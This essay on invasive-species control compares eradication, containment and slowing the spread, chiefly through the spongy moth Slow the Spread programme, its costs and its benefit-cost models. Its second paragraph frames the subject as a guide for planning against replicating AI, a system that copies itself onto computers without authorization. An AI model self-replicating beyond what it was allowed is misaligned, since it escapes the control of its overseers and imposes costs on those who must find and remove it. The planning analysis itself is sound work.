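# When to contain an invader instead of eradicating it: spongy moth, emerald ash borer, fire ants and replicating AI

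## What eradication, containment and slowing the spread mean

One US Department of Agriculture (USDA) programme uses a different strategy against each of three invasive insects that attack trees. It is still trying to eradicate the Asian longhorned beetle. According to the *PPQ 2025 Annual Report*, from USDA's Plant Protection and Quarantine programme, crews search for the beetle and cut or treat trees in four regulated areas, in Massachusetts, New York, Ohio and South Carolina. The emerald ash borer has reached 37 states, and the department no longer regulates it but now releases parasitic wasps that attack it. The spongy moth, whose caterpillars strip oaks and other broadleaved trees, is established in all or part of 20 states. The department restricts what may leave the infested area and works with the states and the Forest Service to slow the moth's spread.

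These campaigns interest people who plan for replicating AI, meaning an AI system that can set up running copies of itself on further computers without authorization. Like an invasive pest, such a system would multiply in places nobody has fully mapped, and responders would pay for every search and every removal. Planners want to know at what speed of spread, and at what cost, they should stop trying to eliminate every copy and instead manage how far the copies spread.

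### The strategies and their tests of success

*Eradication* means removing every individual of a population from a defined area, so that the population is not expected to return unless it is reintroduced. Governments coordinate their rules on plant pests through a treaty, the International Plant Protection Convention (IPPC). The official definition, in the IPPC's *Explanatory document on ISPM 5* (2025), also refers to eliminating a pest "from an area", which can be a country or a borough. USDA counts the longhorned beetle as eradicated from Brooklyn, where inspectors first found it in 1996, although crews found four more infested trees in the Long Island quarantine area in fiscal 2025.

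Eradication can be confirmed only by a long search that finds nothing. USDA declares the Asian longhorned beetle eradicated from an area after at least four years without a find, counted from the last detection to the end of the final survey cycle. A single cycle can take several years. In Worcester County, Massachusetts, crews checked 173,047 trees in fiscal 2025 and found no new infested ones, but still had surveying to do. In *Eradication and containment of non-native forest insects*, Liebhold and Kean (2018) used a worldwide database of eradication attempts and reported that 53 percent of those against forest insects had succeeded, 22 percent had failed and 25 percent had an unknown outcome. Most of the attempts were against small outlying populations of the spongy moth in North America. Without that species, the success rate drops to 40 percent.

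The difficulty of removing the last individuals depends on the species. White and Hastings, in *The role of barrier zones in controlling invasive species*, repeat a warning from 1998 that the last 1 to 10 percent of a population may cost as much to remove as everything before it. But some insect populations can die out without further treatment once they are so sparse that males and females no longer find each other. Ecologists call this dependence of growth on density an Allee effect. Liebhold and Kean point out that where the effect is strong, an eradication crew need only push the population below the density at which it starts to decline on its own. The crew therefore does not necessarily have to kill every insect to eliminate the population.

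*Containment* means keeping a population inside a limited range without removing it there. It succeeds as long as nothing establishes itself outside the line. New Zealand offers a clean example: the European elm bark beetle lives on the North Island, and Liebhold and Kean credit a quarantine on elm wood and nursery stock with keeping it off the South Island. (A sea strait helps, and most containment programmes have no such thing.)

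*Slowing the spread* is the more modest aim of reducing how fast the occupied range grows, without stopping it. Liebhold and Kean include both stopping and slowing under "containment", while the IPPC definition of pest control mentions suppression, containment and eradication but not slowing. Stopping and slowing are worth separating because they have different tests of success. If an insect takes over a new county, containment has failed, but a programme meant only to slow the insect has succeeded if this would otherwise have happened five years earlier.

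Success at slowing an invader is hard to measure because nobody can observe how fast it would have spread without the programme. Managers have to compare the measured speed with an estimate of that speed. *Cost Analysis and Biological Ramifications* (Tobin, 2008) describes how spread is measured in Slow the Spread, the Forest Service's programme along the edge of the spongy moth's range. Staff set out traps baited with the female's scent and use the catches to estimate where a trap would catch 1, 3, 10, 30, 100 or 300 male moths. They draw a line on the map for each number, and the average distance the lines have moved since the previous year is that year's spread.

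*Suppression* reduces an invader's numbers or the damage it does within the range it already occupies. One example is the release of wasps against the emerald ash borer. USDA cites field evaluations in which the wasps and other natural enemies are protecting ash saplings. That counts as successful suppression even in a year when the borer enters new counties.

An experiment by White and Hastings shows that the best way to remove an invader depends on which of these tests a manager adopts. They started colonies of flour beetles in the first of six connected boxes, let them breed and disperse for four generations, and removed beetles at different rates from different boxes. Some treatments imitated a *barrier zone*, a strip along the edge of an invasion where managers monitor and treat the invader to change its speed of spread. A run failed one test if the total passed 500 beetles, and failed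 the other if beetles got beyond the fourth box. Keeping the total down took both heavy removal and a wide barrier. Keeping the beetles from spreading depended more on the width of the barrier than on the rate of removal. Removing three quarters of the beetles from only the first box achieved very little by either test.

Chance also strongly affected the results. Under every treatment, including no treatment, at least one run ended with beetles in the last box and at least one ended with none there. A real invasion happens once, so a weak programme can look effective by chance. The experiment's thresholds were arbitrary, and laboratory boxes are far easier to search than a forest. Both limitations suggest that field results would be harder to interpret.

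*Quarantine* can serve any of these aims. In this field it usually means legal limits on moving goods that may carry the invader out of an infested area, such as firewood or nursery plants. The IPPC uses the word more narrowly, for the official confinement of articles or pests for inspection, testing, treatment, observation or research. USDA quarantines areas infested with the longhorned beetle while trying to eradicate it, and areas infested with the spongy moth while trying to slow its spread. A quarantine does its immediate job if the goods that leave the area are free of the pest, but it doesn't stop insects that leave on their own.

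The choice between eradicating and containing a species has to be made for a particular place, so a government can pursue both aims at once. *Slow the Spread* (Coleman and Liebhold, 2023) describes a four-part national strategy for the spongy moth: suppress outbreaks where the moth is established, slow its spread along the edge of that area, eradicate new populations in the uninfested states, and regulate traffic between infested and uninfested areas. California and Washington planned eradication treatments for 2026, more than a century after Massachusetts gave up trying to eradicate the moth.

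### How an invasion spreads

Most invaders spread in two ways at once. Short-distance movement advances the *population front*, the edge between the continuously occupied range and the area still free of the invader. Occasionally, a few individuals travel much farther and start an *isolated colony* ahead of the front. Ecologists call this combination stratified dispersal.

The spongy moth, for example, travels poorly on its own. Females of the strain established in North America cannot fly, and newly hatched caterpillars drift only short distances on silk threads. But a female lays a few hundred to a thousand eggs in a single mass, and Coleman and Liebhold note that she may lay it on a vehicle or household furniture, so the eggs travel with the owners when they move. Liebhold and Kean report that isolated populations frequently turn up as far away as the Pacific coast states.

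Simple arithmetic shows why scattered colonies matter far more than their size suggests. *Quantifying Spatio-Temporal Variation of Invasion Spread* (2015) models each colony as a circle that grows in radius at a constant rate and sends out founders of new colonies. The following example uses the same geometry with invented numbers.

Suppose the insect's main range is a circle with a radius of 100 kilometres, and its edge advances 5 kilometres a year. After ten years the radius is 150 kilometres, and the occupied area has grown from about 31,400 to about 70,700 square kilometres, a gain of 39,300. Now suppose that people had also carried the insect, at the start, to ten places far beyond the front and far from one another. Each colony begins as a point, and its edge also advances 5 kilometres a year. After ten years each colony is a circle with a radius of 50 kilometres, covering about 7,850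 square kilometres. Together the ten colonies cover about 78,500 square kilometres, twice the area the main range gained.

This happens because an invader gains territory along its edges, and small circles have more edge for their area than large ones. By the tenth year the colonies have a combined edge of about 3,140 kilometres, compared with 940 for the main range.

Colonies also speed up the front when they merge with it. If a colony starts 40 kilometres ahead of the front, and both spread towards each other at 5 kilometres a year, they meet after four years. By then the far side of the colony is 60 kilometres beyond the front's original position. Without the colony, the front would have advanced only 20 kilometres. Along that line, the invasion has averaged 15 kilometres a year, three times its usual speed. This factor of three holds for a jump of any length, because a longer gap takes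 proportionally longer to fill. The invasion moves faster still if the colony founds others before the merger.

Sharov and Liebhold (1998), in *Model of slowing the spread of gypsy moth* (the spongy moth's common name until 2022), modelled colonies that appear ahead of the front, grow and merge with it. They calculated that destroying these colonies, while leaving the main population alone, would cut the rate of spread by 54 percent. In the Appalachian Mountains, where crews began doing this in 1990, the rate had fallen by 59 percent. That figure compares the rate before and after the work began, so something else may have contributed, but it is close to the prediction.

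*Invasion with size-dependent dispersion range* (2026) argues that even extremely rare long-distance jumps can dominate expansion at large scales, making an invader spread far faster than models of short-range movement predict. In earlier models of stratified dispersal, larger colonies sent out more founders, but the distance the founders travelled was fixed. In the 2026 paper's model, that distance also depends on the size of the colony.

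If someone finds an isolated colony while it is small, treating it costs little compared with treating the main range and greatly slows the overall spread. Governments can also act to prevent the jumps that people cause. Liebhold and Kean consider it much more practical to interrupt human transport of insects than to interrupt the insects' natural movement.

### What a delay is worth

Slowing an invasion delays the damage, and later damage counts for less in an economic calculation than the same damage now. Liebhold and Kean remark that ecologists sometimes fail to see this benefit. Slowing the spread can look like a bad bargain because the insect still arrives after the money is spent.

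The *discount rate* is the yearly percentage by which an economist reduces future costs and benefits to compare them with present ones. At a rate of 4 percent, 104 dollars of damage a year from now counts as 100 dollars today. The *present value* of a series of costs or benefits is their sum after this reduction. For a damage of *D* dollars every year forever, starting a year from now, at a discount rate *r*, the sum comes out very simply:

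*D*/(1 + *r*) + *D*/(1 + *r*)² + *D*/(1 + *r*)³ + … = *D*/*r*

Damage of $100 a year forever is equivalent to a loss of $2,500 today at a discount rate of 4 percent, or $1,000 at 10 percent. If only the damage counts, a planner should pay at most that much now to prevent it permanently.

Suppose instead that a programme can only delay the damage by ten years. It saves the first ten payments, which are worth about 811 dollars at a 4 percent discount rate and 614 dollars at 10 percent. The higher rate reduces the value of the delay by only 24 percent, compared with 60 percent for permanent prevention. Other things equal, a high discount rate therefore weakens the case for eradication more than the case for slowing the spread, because so much of the benefit of eradication lies in the distant future.

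The two researchers who modelled the moth's colonies published a second paper in 1998, *Bioeconomics of managing the spread of exotic pest species with barrier zones*, which uses present values of this kind to find the speed of spread at which benefits minus costs are greatest. The speed is negative if the range is shrinking. They found that benefits minus costs can have two separate peaks, one at eradication and one at slowing the spread. Liebhold and Kean write that as an invasion progresses, the best strategy often shifts from eradication to containment, and then from containment to no intervention.

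## Spongy moth: managing a moving front since 2000

In 1868 or 1869 Étienne Léopold Trouvelot, a French artist and amateur entomologist interested in silk moths, accidentally released the spongy moth behind his house in Medford, Massachusetts. About twelve years later his neighbours began to report caterpillars and stripped trees. The moth now occupies about a third of the US area that has suitable trees. Governments first tried to eradicate it, then tried to stop it at a line, and finally settled for slowing its spread.

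### From eradication to a moving barrier

The first eradication campaign, in the 1890s, relied on hand labour. According to Coleman and Liebhold, crews burned egg masses, poured boiling water on them or treated them with creosote. They burned infested trees and sprayed others with arsenic compounds. They also wrapped trunks in burlap and every day killed the caterpillars that had gathered underneath.

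The moth survived, and in 1906 Congress voted money to manage an outbreak in Massachusetts. One weakness of the campaign was that its crews had no good way to find the last survivors. They baited their traps with live female moths in cages, and chemists did not identify the female's scent until 1970.

In 1923 state and federal agencies tried to stop the moth with a barrier zone that ran from Canada to Long Island, along the Champlain and Hudson valleys. States treated infestations to the east, and state and federal crews treated the zone. Coleman and Liebhold judge that this slowed the moth's spread. But the moth had overrun the zone by 1939, and funding ended in 1941, when the United States entered the Second World War.

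A second barrier, set up farther west in 1953, ran from the Adirondack Mountains to the Allegheny Plateau. New York, Vermont and Connecticut relied heavily on the insecticide DDT to defend it. The moth overran this zone too, and the programme ended in 1958. Four years later Rachel Carson attacked the spraying in *Silent Spring*, and concern about DDT's environmental effects eventually ended its use.

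By the early 1970s the moth's range was growing fast, and researchers were looking for other tools. Synthetic scent let crews bait thousands of traps and find colonies far too sparse to strip a tree of its leaves. From 1980 crews could also spray Btk (*Bacillus thuringiensis* var. *kurstaki*), a soil bacterium that kills caterpillars that eat it and persists for less than a week.

From 1988 to 1992, the Appalachian Integrated Pest Management Project combined these tools across 38 counties of Virginia and West Virginia to minimise the moth's spread and damage. A pilot of Slow the Spread followed from 1992 to 1999, with the aim of cutting the rate of spread by about half. When the national programme began in August 2000, the target was a 60 percent cut, from a historical 19.6 kilometres a year to less than 7.8.

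The older barriers were attempts at containment. The present barrier zone moves with the population front, and its managers expect to lose ground.

### One year in the barrier zone

The zone stretches from Lake Superior to the Atlantic coastal plain. Staff position it using the "10-moth line", which marks on a map where the catch is ten males. The action area begins about 10 kilometres beyond that line and is 100 kilometres wide. Moths are rare there, and crews treat isolated colonies. Behind the action area is a strip of infested land about 70 kilometres wide, where staff trap mainly to measure the front's movement.

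Trappers start in the south in late March and may still be hanging traps in the north in July. Between 2000 and 2020 they monitored an average of 67,755 traps a year. The traps are 2 kilometres apart in the half of the action area nearest the front and 3 kilometres apart in the outer half. On infested land the spacing widens to 5 and then 8 kilometres. In a 2008 cost analysis, Tobin explained that traps can be farther apart where moths are abundant because neighbouring traps catch similar numbers, so staff can estimate the numbers in between. Staff can't infer a small colony ahead of the front from catches elsewhere, and a wide grid can miss it.

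During the 2010s, traps in the action area caught an average of 0.8 males each per year, compared with about 20 in the nearer part of the infested strip and 76 in the farther part. Winds sometimes carry males in from infested forest, so a few in a trap don't prove that a colony exists. Staff therefore look for places where catches are clearly higher than those around them.

Trappers collect the last traps by October. A computer program, the *decision algorithm*, then estimates moth density between the traps and outlines each suspected colony. It flagged an average of 730 a year. Dense colonies far from the infested area get the highest priority because they would add the most to the spread. For each colony, the program recommends doing nothing, setting more traps or treating.

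Over the first two decades, the program recommended doing nothing in 44 percent of cases, setting more traps in 27 percent and treating in 13 percent. Most of the others were checks on earlier treatments. Where it recommended treatment, the best trap had caught an average of 92 males, and the colony lay an average of 45 kilometres from the infested area. Where it recommended doing nothing, the averages were 28 males and 18 kilometres. The front will soon absorb a colony that close, so removing it gains little.

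If the size of a colony is unclear, trappers surround it the next summer with a finer grid of traps, spaced 1 kilometre, 500 metres or 250 metres apart. State and federal managers review all of the algorithm's recommendations in the autumn, and the treatments they chose matched them about 86 percent of the time. Managers are more aggressive in Wisconsin, where sparse colonies are more likely to persist. During the winter they consult residents, assess the environmental effects and cut the plan to fit the budget.

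Aircraft spray Btk in April and May, while the caterpillars are small, and usually cover the same block twice, 7 to 10 days apart. Managers choose this treatment where a trap has caught more than 60 males, or where someone has found egg masses or pupae.

For sparser colonies they use *mating disruption*. In June and early July, shortly before the males fly, aircraft release synthetic female scent over the forest, which makes it hard for males to find females. If few enough females mate, the colony dies out through the Allee effect. Mating disruption made up 88 percent of the area treated between 2000 and 2020. It affects only the spongy moth and is cheap. Tobin put the lower dose at $8.34 an acre in 2000–2006, compared with $44 for two applications of Btk.

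Trappers then return to see whether the treatment worked. They can check the same summer after Btk, which is sprayed before the males fly, but wait until the following year after mating disruption. Based on catches before and after treatment, 81 percent of treatments that kill caterpillars and 91 percent of mating disruption treatments succeeded fully or partly. This comparison can't rule out other causes of decline, so some of the successes may be colonies that would have dwindled anyway.

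Finally, staff use the new catches to redraw the 10-moth line and move the zone with it. Michigan left the programme in 2011 because the moth had occupied the whole state. In the central states, especially Ohio, the zone has moved about 90 kilometres back towards the infested area.

### Paying for traps or for treatments

Slow the Spread cost $238 million between 2000 and 2020, or $11.3 million a year, and the federal government paid about three quarters of it. On average, treatments cost $5.5 million a year and trapping cost $4.6 million.

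The search costs nearly as much as the treatment, but it makes the treatment affordable by limiting the area crews have to treat. In an average year crews treated about 179,000 hectares, or 0.8 percent of the action area. Spraying all 23 million hectares with the cheapest dose of scent, at Tobin's price, would cost about $480 million a year, more than forty times the whole budget.

Managers twice economised when federal money ran short. Tobin advised them to keep the traps close together and narrow the action area, because he thought further research could not improve the spacing. The programme had begun narrowing the area in 2007, and by 2008 it was down to 80 kilometres wide. The moth then spread faster where crews had stopped treating, and by 2010 managers had restored the full width.

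In 2012 they tried the opposite, keeping the width but placing all the traps 3 kilometres apart. The wider grid failed to pick up new colonies, as Tobin's argument would suggest. Since 2014 they have used the wide spacing only in the outer half, where fewer colonies arise. This saves about 15,000 traps and $1.17 million a year, and Coleman and Liebhold report no measurable loss of effectiveness.

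Spending is still shifting from treating colonies to searching for them. The full cost of a trap, including placing it, collecting it and handling the data, rose from $47 in 2001 to $101 in 2020. Trapping and data now take close to 60 percent of the money, so the cuts fall on treatments. Since 2018 managers have dropped between 24,000 and 40,000 hectares of treatment for lack of funds, leaving known colonies to grow.

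### How much of the slowdown did the programme cause?

From 2000 to 2020 the front advanced by an average of 2.6 kilometres a year, 87 percent less than the historical rate of 19.6. The programme missed its target in only five of those years. Even if the true average were two standard errors higher, at about 6 kilometres a year, the reduction would be 68 percent.

Regions differed widely from the average. The front retreated by 2.3 kilometres a year in the central states and advanced by 1.6 in the southern states. In the northern region it advanced by 9.6, which is faster than the national target allows. Single years varied even more, from a retreat of 9.7 kilometres in 2004 to an advance of 18 in 2008.

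The choice of baseline hardly affects the headline figure. Tobin cites one estimate of 21.7 kilometres a year without management, drawn from the moth's history, and another of 17 from a population model. Against those, the reduction is 88 or 85 percent. It is harder to know whether the moth would have kept up its old speed after 2000 if nobody had intervened. Tobin also reports that it has spread at anything from 2.6 to 21.1 kilometres a year since its escape, and the bottom of that range equals the programme's average. (Some of the slow spread may itself be due to the earlier barriers.)

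A fungus complicates any comparison of the years before and after management began. *Entomophaga maimaiga*, which kills spongy moth caterpillars, was found in Connecticut in 1989, a year after the Appalachian project began, and spread rapidly through the infested range. The fungus often ends outbreaks, which speed up the moth's spread. In Virginia and West Virginia, researchers found that when an outbreak occurred up to 100 kilometres behind the edge of the range, the range surged forward the following year, probably because people had carried egg masses outwards. If the fungus made outbreaks smaller or shorter, it would have slowed the spread even without aerial treatment. The same doubt applies to the 59 percent fall that Sharov and Liebhold reported in the Appalachians after 1990.

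The size of the fungus's effect is uncertain. A virus was killing caterpillars in dense populations long before 1989, so the fungus may have changed how outbreaks end more than how often they occur. Large outbreaks have continued, including one across much of the Northeast in 2021.

Heat and farmland probably helped to lower the average as well. The range has shrunk on the coastal plain of Virginia and North Carolina, which researchers attribute to summers too hot for the eggs and caterpillars. Along the border of Illinois and Indiana, woods are small and scattered among fields, and colonies rarely establish. But the moth has become established in parts of northern Wisconsin and Minnesota that models had rated too cold for it.

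These findings cast doubt on Coleman and Liebhold's map of the moth's projected range without the programme. In their projection, the front advances 19.6 kilometres a year, so it moves 392 kilometres in twenty years instead of 52, and the moth occupies all of Ohio, Indiana, Wisconsin, Virginia and North Carolina. But they apply that speed everywhere, including the coastal plain, where heat is driving the moth back.

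The best evidence that treatment slows the moth's spread comes from the years when the programme reduced it. The front sped up in the strip that crews had stopped treating, though large outbreaks behind the front in 2008 may also have contributed. But between 2004 and 2020, the area treated fell by more than half while spread stayed mostly below the target. The programme may have targeted its treatments better, or the moth may have become easier to slow.

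The programme has very probably slowed the moth's spread a good deal, because crews have treated about 150 colonies a year that could otherwise have grown and merged with the front. The 87 percent figure measures the gap between two speeds, and disease, heat and landscape account for an unknown part of that gap.

### What the benefit-cost ratios measure

The U.S. Forest Service and its partners in 11 states have completed the treatments for 2026. In Indiana, the 10-moth line had retreated by an average of 2.1 kilometres a year since 2022, and the state planned to treat only 650 acres. It calculated that every dollar spent would bring $260 in benefits.

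That figure appears in the State of Indiana's *Economic Analysis* (2026). The state had arrived at 12.1 to 1 in its *Economic Analysis* (2024) and at 8.5 to 1 in its *Economic Analysis* (2025). All three use the same method:

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the 10-moth line (miles) | 150.4 | 166 | 135 |
| Area to treat (acres) | 24,524 | 36,386 | 650 |
| Estimated benefit | $4,144,723 | $4,574,628 | $3,720,330 |
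| Cost | $341,473 | $539,734 | $14,302 |
| Benefit for each dollar of cost | $12.10 | $8.50 | $260 |

Indiana assumes that the programme cuts the spread by 60 percent, or 7.3 miles a year, and values each mile of reduced spread at $3,775 per mile of the line. This gives a benefit of $27,558 per mile of line, which is then multiplied by the length of the line. The calculation does not include the number of acres treated.

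Between 2025 and 2026 the line became shorter, so the benefit fell by 19 percent. The cost fell by 97 percent because there was so little to treat, which sharply raised the ratio of benefit to cost. If Indiana had sprayed nothing and spent only the $10,785 it set aside for administration, the same method would have produced a ratio of about 345 to 1.

Indiana defends the assumed 60 percent cut by pointing to how slowly its line has moved in recent years. But that record reflects many years of trapping and treatment on both sides of the state border, and any effects of farmland and disease. Calculating a ratio for one year's work requires estimating how much faster the moth would spread if Indiana left that year's colonies alone. The costs are also incomplete because they include no separate item for the trap grid. The 2026 administration budget, which also has to cover monitoring, would pay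 for about a hundred traps at 2020 prices.

The value of $3,775 comes from a 1991 study by the forest economist William Leuschner, which counts damage only in the first year after the moth arrives. In 1996 Leuschner and two colleagues counted damage in every year of an infestation, and the corresponding value is $29,315. The choice of which years to count therefore changes any ratio nearly eightfold. Indiana uses the lower value, which it calls conservative, and used the same dollar amount in 2024, 2025 and 2026 without adjusting it for inflation.

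Sonia Bruck, a research economist at the Forest Service, has a newer analysis and spoke at the agency's May 2026 webinar *Tracking Spongy Moth Defoliations and the Economics of Slowing the Spread*. Indiana's 2026 calculation cites her estimate that the moth would spread 12.2 miles (19.6 kilometres) a year without the programme, the same as the historical figure. The state took no new damage value from her work, so its benefit calculation still uses the 1991 damage estimate.

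Benefit-to-cost ratios for the whole programme are much lower. Coleman and Liebhold cite a 2008 assessment in which Erin Sills estimated a ratio of about 3 to 1 and a net present value of $21 million to $33 million for 2006 to 2026. Tobin gives a ratio of about 4 to 1, taken from the 1996 work.

Indiana's method gives a similar result when applied to the entire front and the entire budget. In 2020 the inner edge of the action area was 2,771 kilometres (about 1,720 miles) long. At $27,558 a mile, the yearly benefit is $47 million, roughly four times the average budget of $11.3 million. This does not independently confirm the result, because it uses the same old damage value and credits the programme with the full 60 percent. But it suggests that the 260 to 1 ratio comes from comparing the benefit of a whole system of control with the cost of one small spraying job.

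### Why western colonies still have to go

Slow the Spread protects the land ahead of the front only if the moth doesn't get there by another route. Even at its historical speed, the front would take more than a century to advance 2,000 kilometres, but an egg mass on a car can travel that far in a few days. If it founds a colony that nobody removes, the western forests lose the delay the programme gave them.

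Coleman and Liebhold write that the programme would become ineffective without quarantine and eradication outside the zone. This is clearly true of colonies a few hundred kilometres ahead of the front, in Missouri or Georgia, which would form new fronts beyond the trapping grid. A colony in Oregon would not speed the moth's arrival in Kentucky, but it would give the government a second front to manage.

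Containing the present front costs about $4,100 a year per kilometre. If a western population grew to a radius of 100 kilometres, its edge would be about 630 kilometres long, and a barrier around it would cost roughly $2.6 million a year at the same rate, rising as the edge lengthened. The Oregon Invasive Species Council's *Investigative Report on Asian Spongy Moth Eradication* (2022) cites a total of up to $60 million for forty years of eradications in Oregon, or at most $1.5 million a year on average. That total leaves out traps, annual surveys and seasonal staff, so the true difference is smaller, but Oregon still has no established population to contain.

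Eradication is feasible there because the colonies are small and few moths arrive to replace those that crews remove. Federal and state agencies have eradicated colonies in 26 states since 1967. In British Columbia, where the government also removes new arrivals, economists estimate the expected yearly benefits at 3.4 to 8.3 times the cost.

Near the front, crews clear a colony only to delay the moth by a few years. They may use the same scent and bacterium and kill every moth in the block, but they expect others to arrive from the infested forest nearby. In Wisconsin, where the moth is established in the east, the state's agriculture department (DATCP) aims to delay its spread in the west while eradicating the isolated populations that appear there.

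## How to calculate when eradication stops paying

Eradication is a sensible aim for a new spongy moth colony in Oregon, but for a front that crosses 11 states it makes more sense to slow the spread. Alexei Sharov and Andrew Liebhold calculated where the aim should change, using the moth as their example, in *Bioeconomics of managing the spread of exotic pest species with barrier zones* (1998).

### The best speed for a long front

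Picture a long, straight front advancing into forest that goes on without limit. Everything is counted per kilometre of front, so a front that advances 5 kilometres takes 5 square kilometres. The model then needs four quantities:

- *D* is the damage, in dollars, that the pest does every year on each infested square kilometre.
- *a* is the discount rate.
- *v* is the speed managers aim for, in kilometres a year. It is negative if they drive the front back.
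- *C*(*v*) is the yearly cost, per kilometre of front, of holding the speed at *v*. It is zero at the pest's uncontrolled speed and rises as *v* falls.

A square kilometre that becomes infested loses *D* dollars every year from then on, which is equivalent to losing *D*/*a* at once. If managers slow the front by one more kilometre a year, they therefore save land worth *D*/*a* every year for each kilometre of front. They should keep slowing it as long as the extra yearly cost is less than that. At the best speed the two are equal:

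*C*′(*v*) = −*D*/*a*

Here *C*′(*v*) is the slope of the cost curve, the change in yearly cost for each extra kilometre a year of speed. It is negative because a faster front costs less to manage. *Economics of invasive species policy and management* (Epanchin-Niell, 2017) notes that models that maximise net benefits generally follow the same reasoning, with investment rising until the last unit brings in just what it costs.

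For the spongy moth, Sharov and Liebhold put the damage at $380 per square kilometre a year, or about $1.50 an acre. *D*/*a* is then $9,500 at a discount rate of 4 percent and $3,800 at 10 percent. (The 1996 damage estimate that Indiana chose not to use works out at about $11,300 per square kilometre, so the lower discount rate gives a similar value.) They took the uncontrolled speed as 21 kilometres a year and used this cost curve:

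*C*(*v*) = 64,150 − 16,040*v* + 15,200 √(*v*² − 6.15*v* + 10)

The formula is easier to understand with some speeds put into it:

| Speed of the front (km a year) | Yearly cost per km of front |
|---|---|
| 21 | $0 |
| 10 | $9,600 |
| 5 | $15,300 |
| 4.08 | $17,700 |
| 3.43 | $21,600 |
| 2.6 | $35,800 |
| 0 | $112,200 |

The curve of yearly cost against the front's speed is nearly straight at both ends, with a sharp bend at about 3 kilometres a year. Well above the bend, slowing the front by another kilometre a year adds roughly $850 to the yearly cost. Well below it, the same reduction adds about $31,000. The bend probably reflects the two ways the moth spreads. Crews can cheaply prevent most of the long jumps by destroying small colonies, but to slow the remaining spread they have to treat the edge of the main population.

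The best speed is 3.43 kilometres a year at a discount rate of 4 percent and 4.08 at 10 percent. The bend keeps these speeds close together. Changing the damage estimate doesn't change the best speed much either. At 4 percent, halving *D* raises it to 3.9 kilometres a year, and doubling *D* lowers it to 2.9. A planner who is unsure what an oak forest is worth can therefore still set a sensible target speed for the front.

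### Why stopping the front is never best

Stopping the moth completely costs about five times as much as limiting its spread to 3.43 kilometres a year. For each kilometre of front, stopping it costs roughly $90,600 more a year and protects an extra 3.43 square kilometres a year, worth $32,600 at a discount rate of 4 percent.

A more destructive pest would justify a slower front, but hardly ever a stationary one. The moth's cost curve has no kink at zero speed, and its slope there is about −$30,800, so stopping the front would be best only if *D*/*a* were almost exactly $30,800. If land were worth slightly more than that, it would pay to push the front back.

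Sharov and Liebhold allow one exception, where there is a natural barrier to spread. Suppose a front 1,000 kilometres long is approaching a neck of land 50 kilometres wide, and the forest broadens again on the far side. At the cost of controlling spongy moth, holding the long front's advance to 3.43 kilometres a year would cost about $21.6 million a year, while stopping the pest at the neck would cost about $5.6 million. If managers let it through, they would soon have to pay for a long front again, so they have a reason to stop it at the neck. The strait between New Zealand's two main islands gives managers the same reason to stop the elm bark beetle there.

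Gaps in an invader's host plants can act as a barrier, as water can. Lampert and Liebhold's *Optimal strategies for utilizing host plant distributions to slow the spread* studies how managers could use such gaps against the spongy moth. It presents this as a way of allocating treatments across space and time, so the gaps would supplement spraying rather than replace it.

### How far the front can advance before eradication loses

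The cost of eradicating an invader from one square kilometre is *E*. For the spongy moth, Sharov and Liebhold used $31,000, or about $125 an acre. This is nearly three times the price Tobin gave for two applications of Btk.

With these figures and a discount rate of 4 percent, eradication beats slowing the spread only while the front has advanced less than 62 kilometres. At a rate of 10 percent, the limit is 16 kilometres. An uncontrolled moth population would spread 16 kilometres in about nine months and 62 kilometres in about three years.

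A simplified calculation, which is not in the 1998 paper, shows how such limits arise. If the front has advanced *x* kilometres, *x* square kilometres are infested behind each kilometre of front. The front's speed without control is *v*₀.

If crews eradicate the pest, they pay *Ex* at once. They end the damage on the infested land, which is worth *Dx*/*a*. They also prevent all future spread. An uncontrolled front would take *v*₀ square kilometres every year, each worth *D*/*a*, and a yearly loss of *Dv*₀/*a* that goes on forever has a present value of *Dv*₀/*a*². The net benefit of eradication is therefore:

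*Dx*/*a* + *Dv*₀/*a*² − *Ex*

If managers slow the front to *v* instead, they leave the infested land as it is. They prevent only part of the future spread, and they pay *C*(*v*) every year. The net benefit is:

*D*(*v*₀ − *v*)/*a*² − *C*(*v*)/*a*

Eradication is the better choice when its net benefit is larger, which simplifies to:

*x*(*E* − *D*/*a*) < *Dv*/*a*² + *C*(*v*)/*a*

The left side is the cost of clearing the infested land minus the value of that land once cleared. The right side is the total cost of slowing the spread, which is the damage on land that the slowed front still invades plus the cost of managing the front forever.

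At a 4 percent discount rate, the right side comes to about $815,000 of damage plus $539,000 of management costs. Dividing the total by *E* − *D*/*a*, which is $21,500, gives a break-even distance of 63 kilometres, close to the paper's 62. At 10 percent the result is 12 kilometres, a quarter below the paper's 16. The simplified version gives a rough estimate because it treats eradication as instantaneous. This may explain the gap, since assumptions about timing matter more when the discount rate is high.

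If *E* is less than *D*/*a*, the left side of the inequality is negative and eradication pays at any size, because every cleared square kilometre is worth more than it costs to clear. At a discount rate of 4 percent, the spongy moth would have to cause $1,240 of damage per square kilometre a year to reach that point. Otherwise, the planner would have to use a discount rate below about 1.2 percent. So two people who agree on every fact about the moth can disagree about whether to eradicate it from a third of the country's suitable forest, only because one of them cares more about the distant future.

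The other consequence is that *v*₀ drops out. Both strategies prevent the uncontrolled invasion, so its speed doesn't directly affect the choice between them. It matters only through *C*(*v*), since a faster invader usually costs more to hold back. That makes slowing the spread less attractive and increases the distance at which eradication still pays. But a fast invader also covers that distance sooner, so the planner has less time to eradicate it before eradication stops paying.

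A planner who compares eradication only with doing nothing will persist with it for far too long. At a 4 percent discount rate, eradicating the moth has a positive net benefit compared with doing nothing until the front has advanced about 232 kilometres, but between 63 and 232 kilometres slowing the spread would do better.

The break-even distance is much more sensitive to the damage estimate than the best speed is. At 4 percent, halving *D* cuts the distance from 63 to 35 kilometres, and doubling *D* raises it to 176. Epanchin-Niell and Hastings (2010), in *Controlling Established Invaders*, conclude that managers should weigh both costs and damages, but that uncertain inputs make this very difficult. Estimates of *D* also tend to be too low, because analysts find it easier to price lost timber than lost scenery or wildlife, and anything they leave out counts as zero. Epanchin-Niell points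 out that a partial count of benefits can be enough to show that a project is worthwhile, but showing that it is not probably takes a full count.

For a circular colony, Sharov and Liebhold found that eradication pays up to a radius of 195 kilometres at a 4 percent discount rate and 45 kilometres at 10 percent. These limits are larger than the distances for a straight front, partly because a circle has less land behind each kilometre of its edge. The edge also gets longer as the colony grows, so slowing it costs more every year. Extending the simplified calculation to a circle that grows at the same speeds gives 185 and 46 kilometres.

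A colony with a radius of 195 kilometres would cover about 119,000 square kilometres, and clearing it at $31,000 per square kilometre would cost $3.7 billion. That is more than 300 times the average yearly budget of Slow the Spread. The model has no budget limit and assumes that eradication will succeed if the money is spent.

### Allowing for failure

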